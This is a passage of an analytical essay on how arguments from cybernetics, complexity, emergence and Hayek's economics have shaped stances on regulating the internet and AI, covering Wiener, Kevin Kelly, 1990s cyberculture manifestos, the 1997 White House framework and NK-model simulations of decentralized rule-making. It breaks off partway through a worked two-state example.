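# How complexity and emergence arguments have shaped stances on regulating AI

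## What do cybernetics, complexity and emergence mean?

Cybernetics is the study of how machines, animals and organizations control themselves through feedback. Complexity science is the study of systems whose behaviour arises from the interaction of many parts. Since the 1990s, people who oppose regulating digital technology have borrowed from both fields. They argue that decentralized systems organize and correct themselves, and that no regulator can know enough to steer them. The argument is now relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because governments are deciding how much to require of developers before a system causes harm.

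Appeals to complexity have led to opposite advice. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, a statement of belief, the venture capitalist Andreessen (2023) calls the market an "adaptive system" and argues that central planning must fail because the economy is too complex. Three months later, Sanyal, Sharma and Dudani (2024) described AI itself as a complex adaptive system and called for a specialist regulator. They did so in *A Complex Adaptive System Framework to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper of the Indian prime minister's economic advisory council, which does not endorse its opinions. The two positions could be compatible in principle, since regulating one technology is not planning the whole economy. They clash because Andreessen also lists among his enemies the precautionary principle, the idea that society should hold back a technology until there is good evidence that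 it is safe.

Some of this disagreement is about values. Some of it comes from a handful of technical words that carry different meanings in different hands.

### Control through feedback

Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician, named cybernetics after the Greek word for steersman. Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, defined it as "control and communication theory, whether in the machine or in the animal". He came to the subject through wartime work on anti-aircraft fire, where the gunner has to aim at where the plane will be when the shell arrives. The predictor he worked on was not a success, according to Pickering in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. Engineers had long used feedback in steam-engine governors and thermostats. Wiener and his colleagues added the claim that the same analysis covers a machine holding its speed and a person reaching for a pencil.

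Feedback occurs when the result of a system's action returns to it as an input. In negative feedback, a deviation sets off a response that reduces it. A thermostat, for example, turns the heating on when the room falls below the set temperature and off when it rises above it. In positive feedback, a deviation sets off a response that enlarges it. A bank run is the standard example. A bank lends out most of its deposits and cannot repay everyone at once, so when some depositors withdraw their money, the bank grows weaker and the others have a reason to withdraw theirs. The words "negative" and "positive" describe only the direction of the response. Andreessen trusts a negative loop, in which buyers drive bad sellers out of the market, and also wants a positive one between intelligence and energy that would "drive them both to infinity".

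Negative feedback does not guarantee stability. Wiener points out that a badly designed thermostat can send a house into violent swings of temperature, and that a ship's steering engine which corrects too sharply, under certain conditions of delay, will overshoot, correct the other way, overshoot further and finally break down. The simplest version of his mathematics shows why. Suppose that each correction arrives after a fixed delay T and equals λ times the deviation that set it off. With no further disturbance, the deviation y follows the rule

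y(t) = −λ · y(t − T)

If λ is 0.5, a deviation of 8 becomes −4, then 2, then −1, and dies away. If λ is 1.5, the same deviation becomes −12, then 18, then −27. Every correction in the second series pushes in the right direction but overshoots, so the deviation keeps growing. For a pure delay of any length, the limit for stability is λ = 1. Wiener also cites a gyrocompass steering system that one feedback loop cannot stabilize but two can. Anyone who says that a market or an industry corrects itself therefore has to show both that errors provoke a response and that the response has the right strength and timing.

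Wiener did not think that markets met this test. He rejected the belief that free competition is a form of homeostasis, the biologists' word for keeping a steady state through feedback. He treated the market as a game with many players, who form coalitions and then betray them, so that no stable outcome emerges. He found much more homeostasis in small communities, where neighbours notice when someone overreaches and can put pressure on him. In large societies, he thought, wealth and privacy shield people from that pressure, and those who seek money and power control the press and the radio.

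Wiener's evidence is thinner than his confident prose suggests. He offered a model and a brief reference to business cycles, with no measurements, and he granted that perfectly ruthless players are an abstraction. He was also sceptical about applying his methods to society at all, because social scientists work with short runs of data and disturb what they study. An investigation of the stock market, he remarked, is likely to upset the stock market. That caution applies to anyone who cites cybernetics in support of a policy, and so to Wiener's own arguments.

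### Complex systems and emergence

Complexity science grew partly out of cybernetics. Murray, Webb and Wheatley acknowledge in *Encountering law's complexity* that the field has no agreed definition of its subject. But the literature repeatedly describes the same traits: order without central control, properties of the whole that the parts lack, and long stable periods that can end abruptly.

A complex adaptive system consists of many parts that adjust to one another, which makes the behaviour of the whole hard to predict from the parts. In a stock market, for example, traders change their strategies in response to prices, news and each other, and each change alters the conditions other traders face.

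Self-organization is order that arises from local interactions without a central director. In some chemical clocks, for example, the liquid changes colour back and forth in a regular rhythm, although nothing outside the beaker keeps time and each molecule reacts only with those near it. Molecules do not learn, so the mixture organizes itself without adapting to anything. Self-organized order can be of no particular use, like this rhythm, or harmful, like a bank run, which also needs no central director. This matters for the policy argument because "self-organizing" sounds like praise.

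"Complex" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025), a white paper on AI governance, distinguishes complex systems from complicated ones. A complicated system, such as most traditionally engineered systems, may have many parts, but experts with enough information can analyze it and predict what it will do. In a complex system, the parts respond to one another and to attempts to control the system.

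Which system a writer has in mind matters, because evidence that one system is complex and corrects its own errors is not evidence about another. Andreessen means the market economy. Sanyal and colleagues mostly mean the AI, and treat individual algorithms as the interacting agents. Paz means the larger arrangement of models, companies, users, institutions and rules. This larger arrangement fits the definition most easily, since companies and users plainly adapt. A single trained model whose internal settings no longer change fits less easily. Its behaviour may be very difficult to predict, but that alone does not make it adaptive.

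Emergence occurs when a whole shows patterns or abilities that its parts do not have individually. For example, a traffic jam can drift backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards.

Philosophers distinguish weak from strong emergence. In weak emergence, the behaviour of the whole is surprising but can in principle be derived from the parts and their interactions. The traffic jam is weakly emergent, since a computer model produces jams when each simulated driver just reacts, a little late, to the car in front. Often the only way to derive the behaviour is to run the simulation. In strong emergence, nobody could derive the behaviour of the whole even with unlimited computing power and complete knowledge of the parts and their interactions. The usual candidate is conscious experience, but philosophers dispute whether even that qualifies.

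Arguments about regulation need only weak emergence. They assume that officials cannot foresee in time what a system will do, which can be true even if its behaviour could in principle be derived, as long as the derivation is far too slow or expensive. Some writers on AI seem to rely on a stronger claim. Sanyal and colleagues call AI "fundamentally unpredictable and non-deterministic", but they draw on the butterfly effect, the growth of tiny differences into large ones, which mathematicians study in fully deterministic equations. Paz writes that the behaviour of complex systems cannot be inferred from elements "in isolation", but this does not rule out that it could be inferred from the elements together with their interactions.

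If, as the weaker reading holds, the obstacle to prediction is a shortage of data, time and computing power, then how much a regulator can foresee is a question of degree. The answer may differ between technologies and change as testing improves, so complexity in this sense cannot settle the question from first principles. Strong emergence would not settle it either, because people can learn from observation how a system tends to behave even if they cannot derive that behaviour from its parts.

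### Hayek's two arguments

The case against steering owes at least as much to economics as to cybernetics. Its main source is Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist who wrote against socialist planning. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) describes the knowledge problem that planners face. Hayek observes that the facts needed to plan an economy never exist in one place, because separate people hold bits of incomplete and often contradictory knowledge. One of his examples is the shipper who makes a living by filling the empty or half-empty holds of tramp steamers, and who knows where the space is this week. Such knowledge cannot reach a planning board as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality, and the decision may depend on those differences.

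Leaving decisions to the "man on the spot" solves only half of the problem, since he knows little beyond his own surroundings. Hayek's answer to the other half is the price system. If a source of tin disappears, or somebody finds a new use for the metal, the price rises. Users of tin economize, and demand grows for the makers of substitutes and of substitutes for those substitutes, though almost none of these people know what started it. Hayek compares prices to a telecommunications system that passes on only the essential information. In the terms of cybernetics, a field not yet named when Hayek wrote, the rise in price is negative feedback on the shortage.

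The market, like language, is thus an example of what Hayek called spontaneous order, which is useful social order that nobody designed. He developed the idea at much greater length in his later *Law, Legislation, and Liberty*.

People who apply Hayek's 1945 essay to regulation tend to leave out two of its features. First, Hayek argues against directing a whole economy according to one plan, and he concedes that a body of well-chosen experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge, though he adds that choosing the experts is itself a problem. Much of what a safety regulator wants to know about a chemical or a machine is scientific knowledge of this kind. Second, his argument depends on prices, which fit dispersed decisions together by carrying the relevant facts from one person to another. Where a harm falls on third parties and has no price, as with much pollution, the people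 on the spot may know a great deal about it without having any reason to act.

Hayek wrote that people stumbled on the price system and that nobody had yet designed an alternative that kept certain of its valued features. He did not claim that undesigned order is the best possible, and he complained that critics distorted the argument by attributing that view to him.

Hayek's tin example, which explains how a market adjusts to the scarcity of one material, is also compatible with Wiener's pessimism about competition. Wiener denied that the economy as a whole settles into a steady state, and an economy can adjust well to individual shortages and still go through booms and crashes.

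In *The theory of complex phenomena* (1964), Hayek moved from what planners can know to what science can predict. He argued that where very many variables interact, researchers can predict patterns but not particular events. An epidemiologist can predict that an infection will spread if each carrier passes it to more than one other person, but not who will catch it. Scheall, in *Lesser degrees of explanation*, calls the obstacle a "data problem" because, even if the theory is sound, researchers have no hope of putting enough data into its models to make precise predictions. That places Hayek's claim on the side of weak emergence.

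The introduction to a reprint of the essay compares his position with chaos theory, which began at about the same time. Chaos theorists work out the conditions under which a system turns from orderly to chaotic, and other researchers can test the answer. A pattern prediction can therefore be quite exact about the pattern, even though chaos theorists do not forecast the exact state of a chaotic system far ahead.

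A regulator who can predict only patterns should not direct particular outcomes, such as which products succeed. But predicting a pattern may be enough for a general rule. For example, health authorities can order precautions based on the infection rate without knowing who will get sick. Cybernetics adds another limit, Ashby's law of requisite variety, which says that a regulator needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances that need different responses.

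### From light-touch oversight to rules in advance

The policies in dispute range from light-touch oversight to rules in advance. Light-touch oversight relies on markets, self-regulation and liability after harm, with few duties imposed beforehand. Rules in advance are legal duties that apply before harm occurs, such as testing, licensing or reporting. Sanyal and colleagues arranged the major powers in a similar way at the start of 2024, from a hands-off United States through a permissive Britain and a European Union that sorts AI systems by risk, to direct bureaucratic control in China. Their scale measures state control and extends further than the range used here, since a government can require safety tests without directing an industry.

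The two ends also overlap. Liability formally applies after harm occurs, but a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to take care beforehand.

Rules set in advance differ greatly in how much foresight they require. Officials who sort AI systems into risk classes must judge beforehand which uses are dangerous. Paz objects that a use may become dangerous in a new setting, and that companies will redesign their products to fall into a class with lighter rules. A stock exchange's circuit breaker requires much less foresight, because it halts trading when an index falls past a set threshold, whatever the cause. Whoever sets the threshold may choose badly, but doesn't have to forecast the crash. Sanyal and colleagues can therefore reject predicting risks and still want partitions between systems, human overrides and audits in place from the start.

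People draw two inferences from the shared premise that nobody can predict a complex system in detail. The first is "complex, so do not steer", because regulators will know less than the people they regulate, their interventions will misfire in ways they cannot foresee, and the system will deal with its errors better if left alone. This inference depends on the system having feedback that returns it to acceptable behaviour soon enough and without outside help. The second is "complex, so build in safeguards". Since nobody can foresee which failure will come, limits, barriers and means of stopping the system should be in place beforehand. Paz draws this second inference, and insists that acknowledging complexity "does not mean abandoning governance". Murray and colleagues come close to it when they say that no form of regulation is perfect and that there is only the chance of failing less often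 and reacting more adeptly. The second inference depends on safeguards that work without a detailed forecast and do less damage than the failures they prevent.

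## How did 1990s cyberculture turn complexity into a case against regulation?

The argument that a system should not be steered because it is complex became popular in the 1990s among writers and entrepreneurs around San Francisco Bay who thought of the internet as almost a living system. They took their examples from biology and computer science, and much of their distrust of government from the 1960s counterculture. Some of their vocabulary appeared in a White House policy paper in 1997, although most of the paper's reasons came from ordinary economics.

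### From communes to *Wired*

In *From counterculture to cyberculture*, Turner (2006) traces the background to the circle around Stewart Brand, a Californian writer and publisher. In 1968 Brand launched the *Whole Earth Catalog* for the tens of thousands of young people setting out to found communes. In 1985 he brought bohemians and technologists together again on the WELL, an early online conferencing system. Members of his network, including Kevin Kelly, Esther Dyson and John Perry Barlow, helped create the magazine *Wired* in 1993.

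Turner traces the link between communes and cold-war computing back to the military research laboratories, where scientists, soldiers and administrators worked across disciplines with unusual freedom. They began to think of institutions as living organisms and of social networks as webs of information. The people who left for the communes had given up on political parties and protest marches, and hoped to change society through tools and altered consciousness instead. They read Wiener and found in cybernetics a picture of the globe as a single pattern of information, in which harmony seemed possible without politics. That picture largely left out Wiener's own pessimism about free competition.

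The circle's politics changed over time. *CoEvolution Quarterly*, another of Brand's magazines, had the Black Panthers as guest editors in 1974 and later became a software catalog. By the 1990s, according to *That Deep Romantic Chasm*, an essay on libertarianism and computer culture, Brand and his friends were important promoters of economic conservatism. When the journalist Tony Durham suggested to Kelly that his crowd had simply moved right in middle age, Kelly preferred the word "libertarian" and described a new politics that saw free-market capitalism as "a terribly good thing". He added that Americans were "pathologically individualistic" and needed to swing back towards community, though he could not say what that would look like.

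*Wired*, founded by Louis Rossetto and Jane Metcalfe, carried this outlook to a wide readership. In *Digerati* (1996), Edge's book of interviews with technology figures, Kelly recalled that the magazine reached a US circulation of 300,000 in two and a half years. He called it very optimistic but not uncritical, and he doubted that the internet's social effects would all be good.

How much credit Brand's circle deserves is open to dispute. *How the Internet Got Its Groove*, a review of Turner's book in Issues in Science and Technology, criticizes Turner for giving too much weight to Brand and the West Coast and for being selective about government. The key politician in Turner's account is Newt Gingrich, who led the Republicans to power in Congress, but a Democratic administration wrote light-touch oversight of the internet into a national strategy.

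### Beehives, flocks and networks

Kelly was *Wired*'s executive editor and a former editor of the *Whole Earth Review*. In *Out of Control*, Kelly (1994) looked for principles common to everything that organizes itself. He grouped organisms, ecologies, robots, corporations and economies together as "vivisystems", which he also called "complex adaptive systems", among other names.

Kelly's favourite example is the beehive. When a colony is about to move, it sends out half a dozen scouts to inspect hollow trees and wall cavities. Each scout returns and dances on the surface of the resting swarm, and the better her site, the more theatrically she dances. Other bees inspect the sites with the liveliest dances and, if they agree, join in when they return. The added dancers attract more visitors, who join in too, until one site wins. Hardly any bee except the scouts has seen more than one site.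 In *Out of Control*, Kelly calls this an "election hall of idiots" that works marvelously, and declares it "the true nature of democracy and of all distributed governance".

The example of the bees doesn't support so broad a conclusion. Bees choose a home through positive feedback, which also drives bank runs, but they choose well because they dance more vigorously for better sites and because a good home for one bee is good for all. The hive therefore shows that simple creatures without a leader can make good choices if their signals are reliable and their interests coincide. Voters and companies often have conflicting interests, and much of government consists of settling those conflicts.

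In *Out of Control*, Kelly also drew on artificial life, the attempt to build lifelike systems in software and machines. Craig Reynolds, for example, programmed simulated flocks that could keep adding birds without changing structure. This is some of the best-supported material in the book, because people had built these systems and watched them run. Kelly wrote that engineers had already transferred self-replication, self-governance, limited self-repair, mild evolution and partial learning from living things to machines.

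A third source was the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems in New Mexico. The biologist Stuart Kauffman, who worked there, simulated networks of simple connected units and varied the number of links per unit to see which networks adapted best to a changing environment. With too few links, a useful change in one place did not spread. With too many, each unit received so many conflicting influences that whole regions of the network froze, which Kauffman called a "complexity catastrophe". The best number of links per unit was in the single digits, in some networks below two, and it hardly changed as the network grew. Although he was an editor at *Wired*, Kelly concluded that faxes, junk mail and shared databases were adding links between people without making society more adaptable.

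In *Out of Control*, Kelly raises the idea that where information flows freely, democracy becomes an "unavoidable self-organizing strong attractor". An attractor is a state that a system tends towards from many starting points. Kauffman liked the parallel and described democracy as a way for conflicting minorities to reach fluid compromises. But he warned that the wider train of thought, from molecules to inventions to the wealth of nations, was "just intuitive", and his simulations did not include voters or governments.

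Mitchell (1995), a computer scientist and one of the institute's own researchers, objected to the way Kelly presented the science. Reviewing the book for *Technology Review*, she enjoyed the reporting but found the philosophy vague and mystical. Kelly had written that swarms obey their own logic and their own kind of causality, and that networks convey "a power beyond understanding". In plainer language, Mitchell wrote, networks have many connected parts, people can use them to compute and to model nature, and their behaviour is generally hard to analyze mathematically. She called the mystical version "paradoxically, anti-scientific", because the goal of science is to find the mechanisms.

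The translation matters for regulation, though her review is not about that subject. People can still test, monitor and repair a system that is merely hard to analyze, but an official could do much less about a power beyond understanding.

### The step from description to advice

The step from describing complex systems to prescribing how to govern them is clearest in the last chapter of *Out of Control*, "The Nine Laws of God". Kelly introduces the laws as principles at work in systems as different as biological evolution and the computer game SimCity, but he words them as commands, such as "Control from the bottom up" and "Honor your errors". He argues that everything in a highly connected network happens at once, so wide and fast-moving problems get around any central authority. He concludes that governance must arise from small local acts, and that "only a mob can steer" where change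 is rapid and massive.

Even if central authority is too slow, this conclusion needs further support. Local responses have to be fast and strong enough, without overshooting like the steering engine in Wiener's example. The result also has to be acceptable to the members, and here Kelly's evidence counts against him. He explains that swarms are resilient because "Individuals don't count", so the whole persists while its parts die and others replace them. He mentions the frog that lays thousands of eggs for a couple of surviving offspring. A banking system can likewise survive while many of its customers lose their savings, but regulators are usually there to protect the parts, such as depositors, patients or passengers.

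Kelly acknowledges in *Out of Control*, under the heading "Apparent Disadvantages", that swarms waste resources, start slowly, and are hard to control, predict or understand. Emergent novelty is fun in a video game, he writes, but in air traffic control it "would be a national emergency". His rule of thumb is to use "clockware", meaning conventional sequential machinery, for jobs that demand supreme control, and "swarmware" for jobs that demand supreme adaptability. He says most jobs need some of both, and he expects people who build autonomous robots to give up some adaptability to keep the robots from going off on their own.

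Under this rule, whether to let go of control depends on the job, but the rule gives no way to tell which jobs suit a swarm and which need control. Kelly treated the economy as a job for a swarm. He thought nobody could control it from outside and people could only "slightly" tweak it from within. He did not explain why banking or food safety should be left to a swarm when air traffic control should not.

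Later in *Out of Control*, Kelly retreats further and says the word he wants is "co-control". He gives the example of airliners. The computer on the Airbus A320 prevented the pilot from banking more than 67 degrees or pointing the nose more than 30 degrees up or down, and the pilot could not override it. On British Airways 747s, pilots had to override the computer six times in 1989 when it wrongly cut engine power, an error that could have been fatal. Boeing blamed a software bug. Kelly concludes that pilot and machine will share control in a constant tussle. People who argue that complex systems need built-in safeguards ask for fixed limits and a working override, and engineers had to put both in place before the flight.

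In *Kevin Kelly's Complexity Theory*, the left-wing social theorists Best and Kellner accuse Kelly of using nature to make a particular economic order look inevitable. Their strongest argument is that his reasoning is circular. Adam Smith's invisible hand began as a metaphor for markets. Kelly finds it in ecosystems, the internet and life itself, then treats the market as natural because it resembles them. His book *Out of Control* supports this charge, placing "the mystery of the Invisible Hand" in the Net and calling the network "nearly synonymous with democracy or the market".

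They also reject his claim that nobody is in control, since particular corporations, groups and individuals hold a great deal of power. Another of his nine laws, "Cultivate increasing returns," supports their objection. It means that success breeds success, or in his words, "Them that has, gets." A market that follows this law may begin as a swarm of small competitors and end with only a few large ones.

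Best and Kellner are less fair when they present Kelly as wanting no human interference at all in the new economy. Kelly compares guiding a swarm to herding sheep, with force applied at the crucial points. Best and Kellner acknowledge his idea of co-control but object, largely correctly, that he develops it for machines and leaves its relevance to the economy unclear.

Thirty-two years later, in *Still Out of Control*, Kelly (2026) stood by the nine principles but regretted the title, because he had meant a new kind of control, not the loss of control. He also regretted leaving out news and social networks. He allowed that complete decentralization may not take people all the way to what they want, though he thought the bottom is usually the best place to start. He now calls neural networks, the technology behind current AI, the prime example of a decentralized and emergent system. His own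 rule of thumb would then count against relying on them alone where a job demands supreme control.

### The manifestos

Others made the same argument more briefly and with fewer reservations. *Cyberspace and the American Dream* (Dyson, Gilder and colleagues, 1994) became known by its subtitle, the "Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age". Dyson and Gilder wrote it with George Keyworth, a former science adviser to President Reagan, and the futurist Alvin Toffler. It uses Toffler's scheme of history, in which a First Wave economy depends on land, a Second Wave economy on machines and mass production, and a Third Wave economy on knowledge.

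"Cyberspace and the American Dream: A Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age" (1994) describes cyberspace as "more ecosystem than machine" and calls the complexity of Third Wave society "too great for any centrally planned bureaucracy to manage". It concludes that thousands of government interventions no longer make sense, such as barring entrepreneurs from new markets and requiring computers to contain a "clipper chip", which would have given officials a way into encrypted communications.

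The premise is about central planning, but the conclusion covers much more. Deciding who may enter a market resembles planning, but a rule against fraud does not require officials to manage anyone's business. The paper itself calls defining property rights a central function of government and says markets cannot work without them.

Their main evidence is the computer industry. In 1980 IBM held over half of the world market, and within a decade start-ups selling personal computers had overtaken older companies. They write that government would have struggled to control such fast change "even had it been paying attention". The government was in fact paying attention, since the Justice Department pursued an antitrust case against IBM from 1969 to 1982. It is debatable whether the case helped the newcomers, but it makes the computer industry an imperfect example of an industry left alone.

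They also write that the Third Wave moves every institution "inexorably" beyond centralization, but that it will not fulfill its potential unless people repeal Second Wave laws. Carol, in *Save the Wave*, an open letter to "cyber-intellectuals", pointed to this air of inevitability and called the philosophy "Libertarian-Lite".

Michael Rothschild had used the ecosystem metaphor earlier, in his 1990 book *Bionomics*, which presented the market economy as an evolving ecosystem that nobody planned. His project was connected to the manifesto by Dyson and colleagues, since an online copy of the manifesto referred questions about its discussion group to an address at bionomics.org. In California, a group of futurists called the Extropians were also making spontaneous order one of their principles.

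An ecosystem that nobody planned can still collapse, lose species or settle into a state that its inhabitants would not have chosen. Forest and fishery managers limit what others may take. The comparison therefore fits conservation law about as well as laissez-faire, and those who used it must have had other reasons for preferring laissez-faire.

John Perry Barlow took the metaphor furthest. He wrote lyrics for the Grateful Dead and had co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. In 1996 he told Edge that Kelly contributed "a great part of what I would otherwise regard as my thinking". That year he also published *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, addressed to the governments of the industrial world. He told them that they had no sovereignty over cyberspace, which he described as an act of nature that grew by itself through its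 users' collective actions. He expected its governance to emerge from ethics, enlightened self-interest and concern for the common good.

Barlow's main argument was that governments had no legitimacy online because the people there had not consented to their rule. That argument does not depend on the internet being complex. Complexity matters to his further assumption that good governance will emerge if governments stay away. He offered no mechanism for dealing with self-interest that is not enlightened.

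In their 1995 essay "The Californian Ideology", the British media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron attacked the history behind such claims. They described a blend of hippie individualism and entrepreneurial ambition, held together by faith in technology. Its adherents, they argued, had forgotten how much public money had gone into computing and the internet. This history weakens the comparison with nature, because engineers working on public contracts chose the network's decentralized design, so the order that grew on it was partly planned. It does not show that regulation would have helped, since a government can fund research without regulating what comes of it.

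### The White House adopts the vocabulary

In July 1997 the White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, the Clinton administration's strategy for business on the internet, which others would later propose as a model for AI. It rests on five principles:

1. The private sector should lead, and where collective action is necessary, governments should encourage industry to regulate itself.
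2. Governments should avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce, including new taxes and tariffs.
3. Where governments do have to act, they should aim for a "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple" legal environment.
4. Governments should recognize the unique qualities of the internet.
5. Governments should help electronic commerce to work globally, under consistent rules wherever the buyer and seller live.

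The fourth comes closest to Kelly. In it, the White House credits the internet's success in part to its "decentralized nature and to its tradition of bottom-up governance". The full text adds that these traits create logistical and technological difficulties for existing kinds of regulation. Neither claim implies that the internet corrects its own errors. The recommendation is correspondingly mild: rules written over sixty years for telephones, radio and television may not fit the internet, and governments should regulate only where necessary for an important goal on which there is broad consensus.

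The Framework's best evidence for bottom-up governance is the development of technical standards. Practitioners developed them through voluntary organizations that required a working demonstration before formally accepting a standard. This worked well, but the participants largely shared an interest in the outcome, as bees do when choosing a home, because nearly everyone gains when computers can communicate. Privacy is different, since a company may profit from data that its customers would rather keep private. Internet lawyers were still arguing in 1998 about how far the success of private rule-making would extend.

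Ira Magaziner, the presidential adviser who supervised the work, explained his reasons in an interview that Harris published as *Ira Magaziner*. He began with the standard economics of market failure, which has nothing to do with complexity. Governments had regulated broadcasting because the airwaves had room for only a few channels, which made the industry an oligopoly from the start. They had regulated telephone companies because networks cost so much to build that each became a natural monopoly. He thought neither reason applied to the internet, because it had almost unlimited bandwidth and large companies from several industries were competing on it. This argument depends on facts about the market, so it would support regulation again if a few companies came to dominate.

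His point about speed is closer to cybernetics. Technology and markets were moving fast, while government acts slowly and is inflexible once it acts. Wiener's mathematics of delayed correction supports this worry. But government's speed has to be compared with that of the alternative, and industry bodies also take time to agree. A slow agency can also be a reason to build a faster one.

The argument from uncertainty rests most clearly on complexity. "Nobody really knows for sure where things are headed," Magaziner said. This uncertainty is a reason not to write detailed rules based on a forecast. Companies can't predict the future any better than officials can, but many companies can try different things and abandon the failures. For electronic payments, the White House concluded from the same uncertainty that governments should monitor experiments case by case for the time being, and that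 they might later have to act to keep payment systems safe.

Magaziner also thought government "too centralized to match the digital age". This assumes that a decentralized system needs a decentralized government. Ashby's law only partly supports that idea, because it is about how many different responses a regulator has, not how many authorities there are. One body of contract law, for example, can handle millions of different bargains.

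His fifth principle even called for considerable coordination from above. Magaziner wanted governments to agree on a common framework within two and a half years, so that a digital signature would mean the same thing in 150 countries. He said he was often asking them to agree not to act, but keeping the internet free of conflicting national rules was still a large intergovernmental project.

The Framework should not, then, be treated as Kelly's book turned into policy. Brockman's introduction in *Digerati* called the book a bible for business and technology, but Kelly remembers that it got very few American reviews and most people ignored it. The White House could have picked up words like "decentralized" and "bottom-up" from the engineers who ran the internet, or from the public, since Magaziner's team posted its drafts online and adopted dozens of suggestions. Magaziner accepted the description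 of his approach as practical rather than doctrinal. He also did not oppose government in general, and in the same interview he said that it should guarantee everyone access to affordable health care.

### What the Framework left to government

The White House gave government more duties than its first principle suggests. Governments were to prevent fraud, ensure competition, protect intellectual property and privacy, and help settle disputes. Consumer protection was "an area where government action is appropriate". In telecommunications, the administration wanted independent regulators to enforce antitrust rules and ensure that rival networks could connect at fair prices. These measures were meant to keep the market competitive, as Magaziner's economic case required.

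The administration and the Magna Carta disagreed about copyright and encryption. The Magna Carta suggested that markets might already be finding ways to pay creators without copyright, while the White House wanted new copyright treaties. The Magna Carta had also attacked the Clipper chip, while the White House promoted encryption with "key recovery", a system of spare keys that would also let police with lawful authority read messages. The administration described this system as market-driven, but companies had not asked for police access.

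Self-regulation faced its hardest test in privacy. Magaziner expected citizens to bring their complaints to government. Officials would then pass them on to industry bodies and suggest that they write good codes of conduct, because otherwise there would be "tremendous pressure on us to legislate". In cybernetic terms this is negative feedback, but the system does not correct itself without outside intervention, because the government relays the complaints and the threat of a law gives companies a reason to respond. The White House made that threat explicit for children's data, saying that government action might be necessary if industry did not act promptly. For privacy in general, it promised to reconsider its policy if private efforts failed, but did not say how long it would wait or what would count as failure.

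## When does dividing rule-making among many authorities work?

The cyberculture writers praised decentralization mostly by analogy, without working out how much of it is useful. Two American internet lawyers, David Post and David Johnson, took up that question with a computer model in *'Chaos Prevailing on Every Continent'* (1999). They treated law-making as a search for good combinations of rules and asked when many separate authorities search better than one. They concluded that the answer depends on how strongly each authority's decisions affect its own members compared with everyone else. The same condition bears on whether American states should write their own AI laws.

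### The NK model

Post and Johnson took their model from Stuart Kauffman, the Santa Fe biologist whose simulated networks Kelly had also used. The model has N parts, each of which can be in one of two states, like a light bulb that is on or off. Each part receives a payoff that depends on its own state and on the states of K other parts. If K is 2, for example, a bulb and the two bulbs that affect it can be on or off in eight combinations, and the modeller gives each combination a random payoff between 0 and 1. The score of the whole system is the average payoff:

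F = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N) / N

The task is to find the arrangement of states with the highest F. If K is 0, this is easy, because each bulb can be set to the state that gives it the highest payoff. As K grows, switching one bulb changes the payoffs of more of the others, and a switch that raises one bulb's payoff often lowers its neighbours' payoffs. Nobody can try every arrangement, since even 100 bulbs have 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements, a 31-digit number.

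A simple way to search is to pick a bulb at random, switch it, and keep the change if F rises. It usually gets stuck at an arrangement that no single switch can improve, although much better ones exist. Johnson and Post, in *The New 'Civic Virtue' of the Internet*, compare this search to a walker who only steps uphill and gets stuck on top of a foothill, because reaching a higher peak would mean going down first.

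Kauffman, Macready and Dickinson (1994), in *Divide to Coordinate*, tried a different rule, called patching. They divided the system into blocks, or patches, and kept a switch if it raised the payoff of its own patch, even if it lowered the score of the whole system. Such a switch can move the system off a low peak, after which the other patches adjust and the score may climb higher than before.

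Patches can also be too small. Suppose one bulb does best when it matches its neighbour, while the neighbour does best when the two differ. If each bulb is its own patch, one of them can always do better by switching, so they never settle. Kauffman and colleagues found that the best divisions are often close to the point where the system stops settling.

In *Exploring modularity and hierarchy in the NK-landscape* (2008), Campbell, Feeney and colleagues repeated the experiment on a smaller scale at a Santa Fe Institute summer school. They arranged 14,400 parts in a 120-by-120 lattice and linked each part to its K nearest neighbours. They reversed the scoring, so lower numbers are better, and a random arrangement would score about 0.5.

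| Links per part (K) | Patches of 1 × 1 | 5 × 5 | 10 × 10 | 20 × 20 | One patch of 120 × 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.409 | 0.288 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.285 |
| 8 | 0.456 | 0.301 | 0.302 | 0.301 | 0.302 |
| 12 | 0.472 | 0.327 | 0.307 | 0.312 | 0.315 |
| 24 | 0.485 | 0.410 | 0.357 | 0.339 | 0.344 |

With 4 or 8 links per part, dividing the lattice brought no clear benefit. With 12 links, patches of 10 × 10 lowered the cost from 0.315 to 0.307, and with 24 links the best patches were larger. Kauffman's result therefore holds for strongly linked systems, but Campbell and colleagues describe the improvement as very small. Dividing too finely did much more harm. With 12 links, making every part its own patch raised the cost to 0.472, an increase about twenty times as large as the reduction from the best patches.

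Campbell and colleagues found only small differences when they tried networks other than lattices, and could not show that these were consistently significant. In *Division of Labor, Organizational Coordination and Market Mechanisms in Collective Problem-Solving*, Marengo and Dosi used a different model of trial and error and found that a decentralized structure is very unlikely ever to reach the best solution if the parts of the problem depend on each other. This is compatible with Kauffman's result, because patching can beat a poor search and still miss the best arrangement. But Marengo and Dosi's finding makes decentralization a doubtful general remedy for complexity.

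### An example with two states

A small invented example shows when patching helps. States A and B both have an old rule and could adopt a new one. Each cell of the table gives A's payoff, then B's.

| Rules | Effects stay inside | Exported harm | Shared gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both old | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| A new, B old | 5, 4 | 5, 1 | 5, 1 |
| A old, B new | 4, 3 | 1, 5 | 1, 5 |
| Both new | 5, 3 | 2, 2 | 6, 6 |

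If effects stay inside each state, A adopts the new rule, B keeps the old one, and the total rises from 8 to 9. A national authority that changed one state's rule at a time and judged each change by the total would make the same choices. In the model, dividing authority therefore makes no difference in this case, though in practice it could help because, as Hayek argued, people in each state may know their own conditions better.

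In the case of exported harm, A adopts the new rule because it moves A from 4 to 5, and B drops from 4 to 1. B then adopts the rule too, because that moves B from 1 to 2. Both end up with 2, and the total falls from 8 to 4. The national authority would have refused A's change because it lowers the total to 6.

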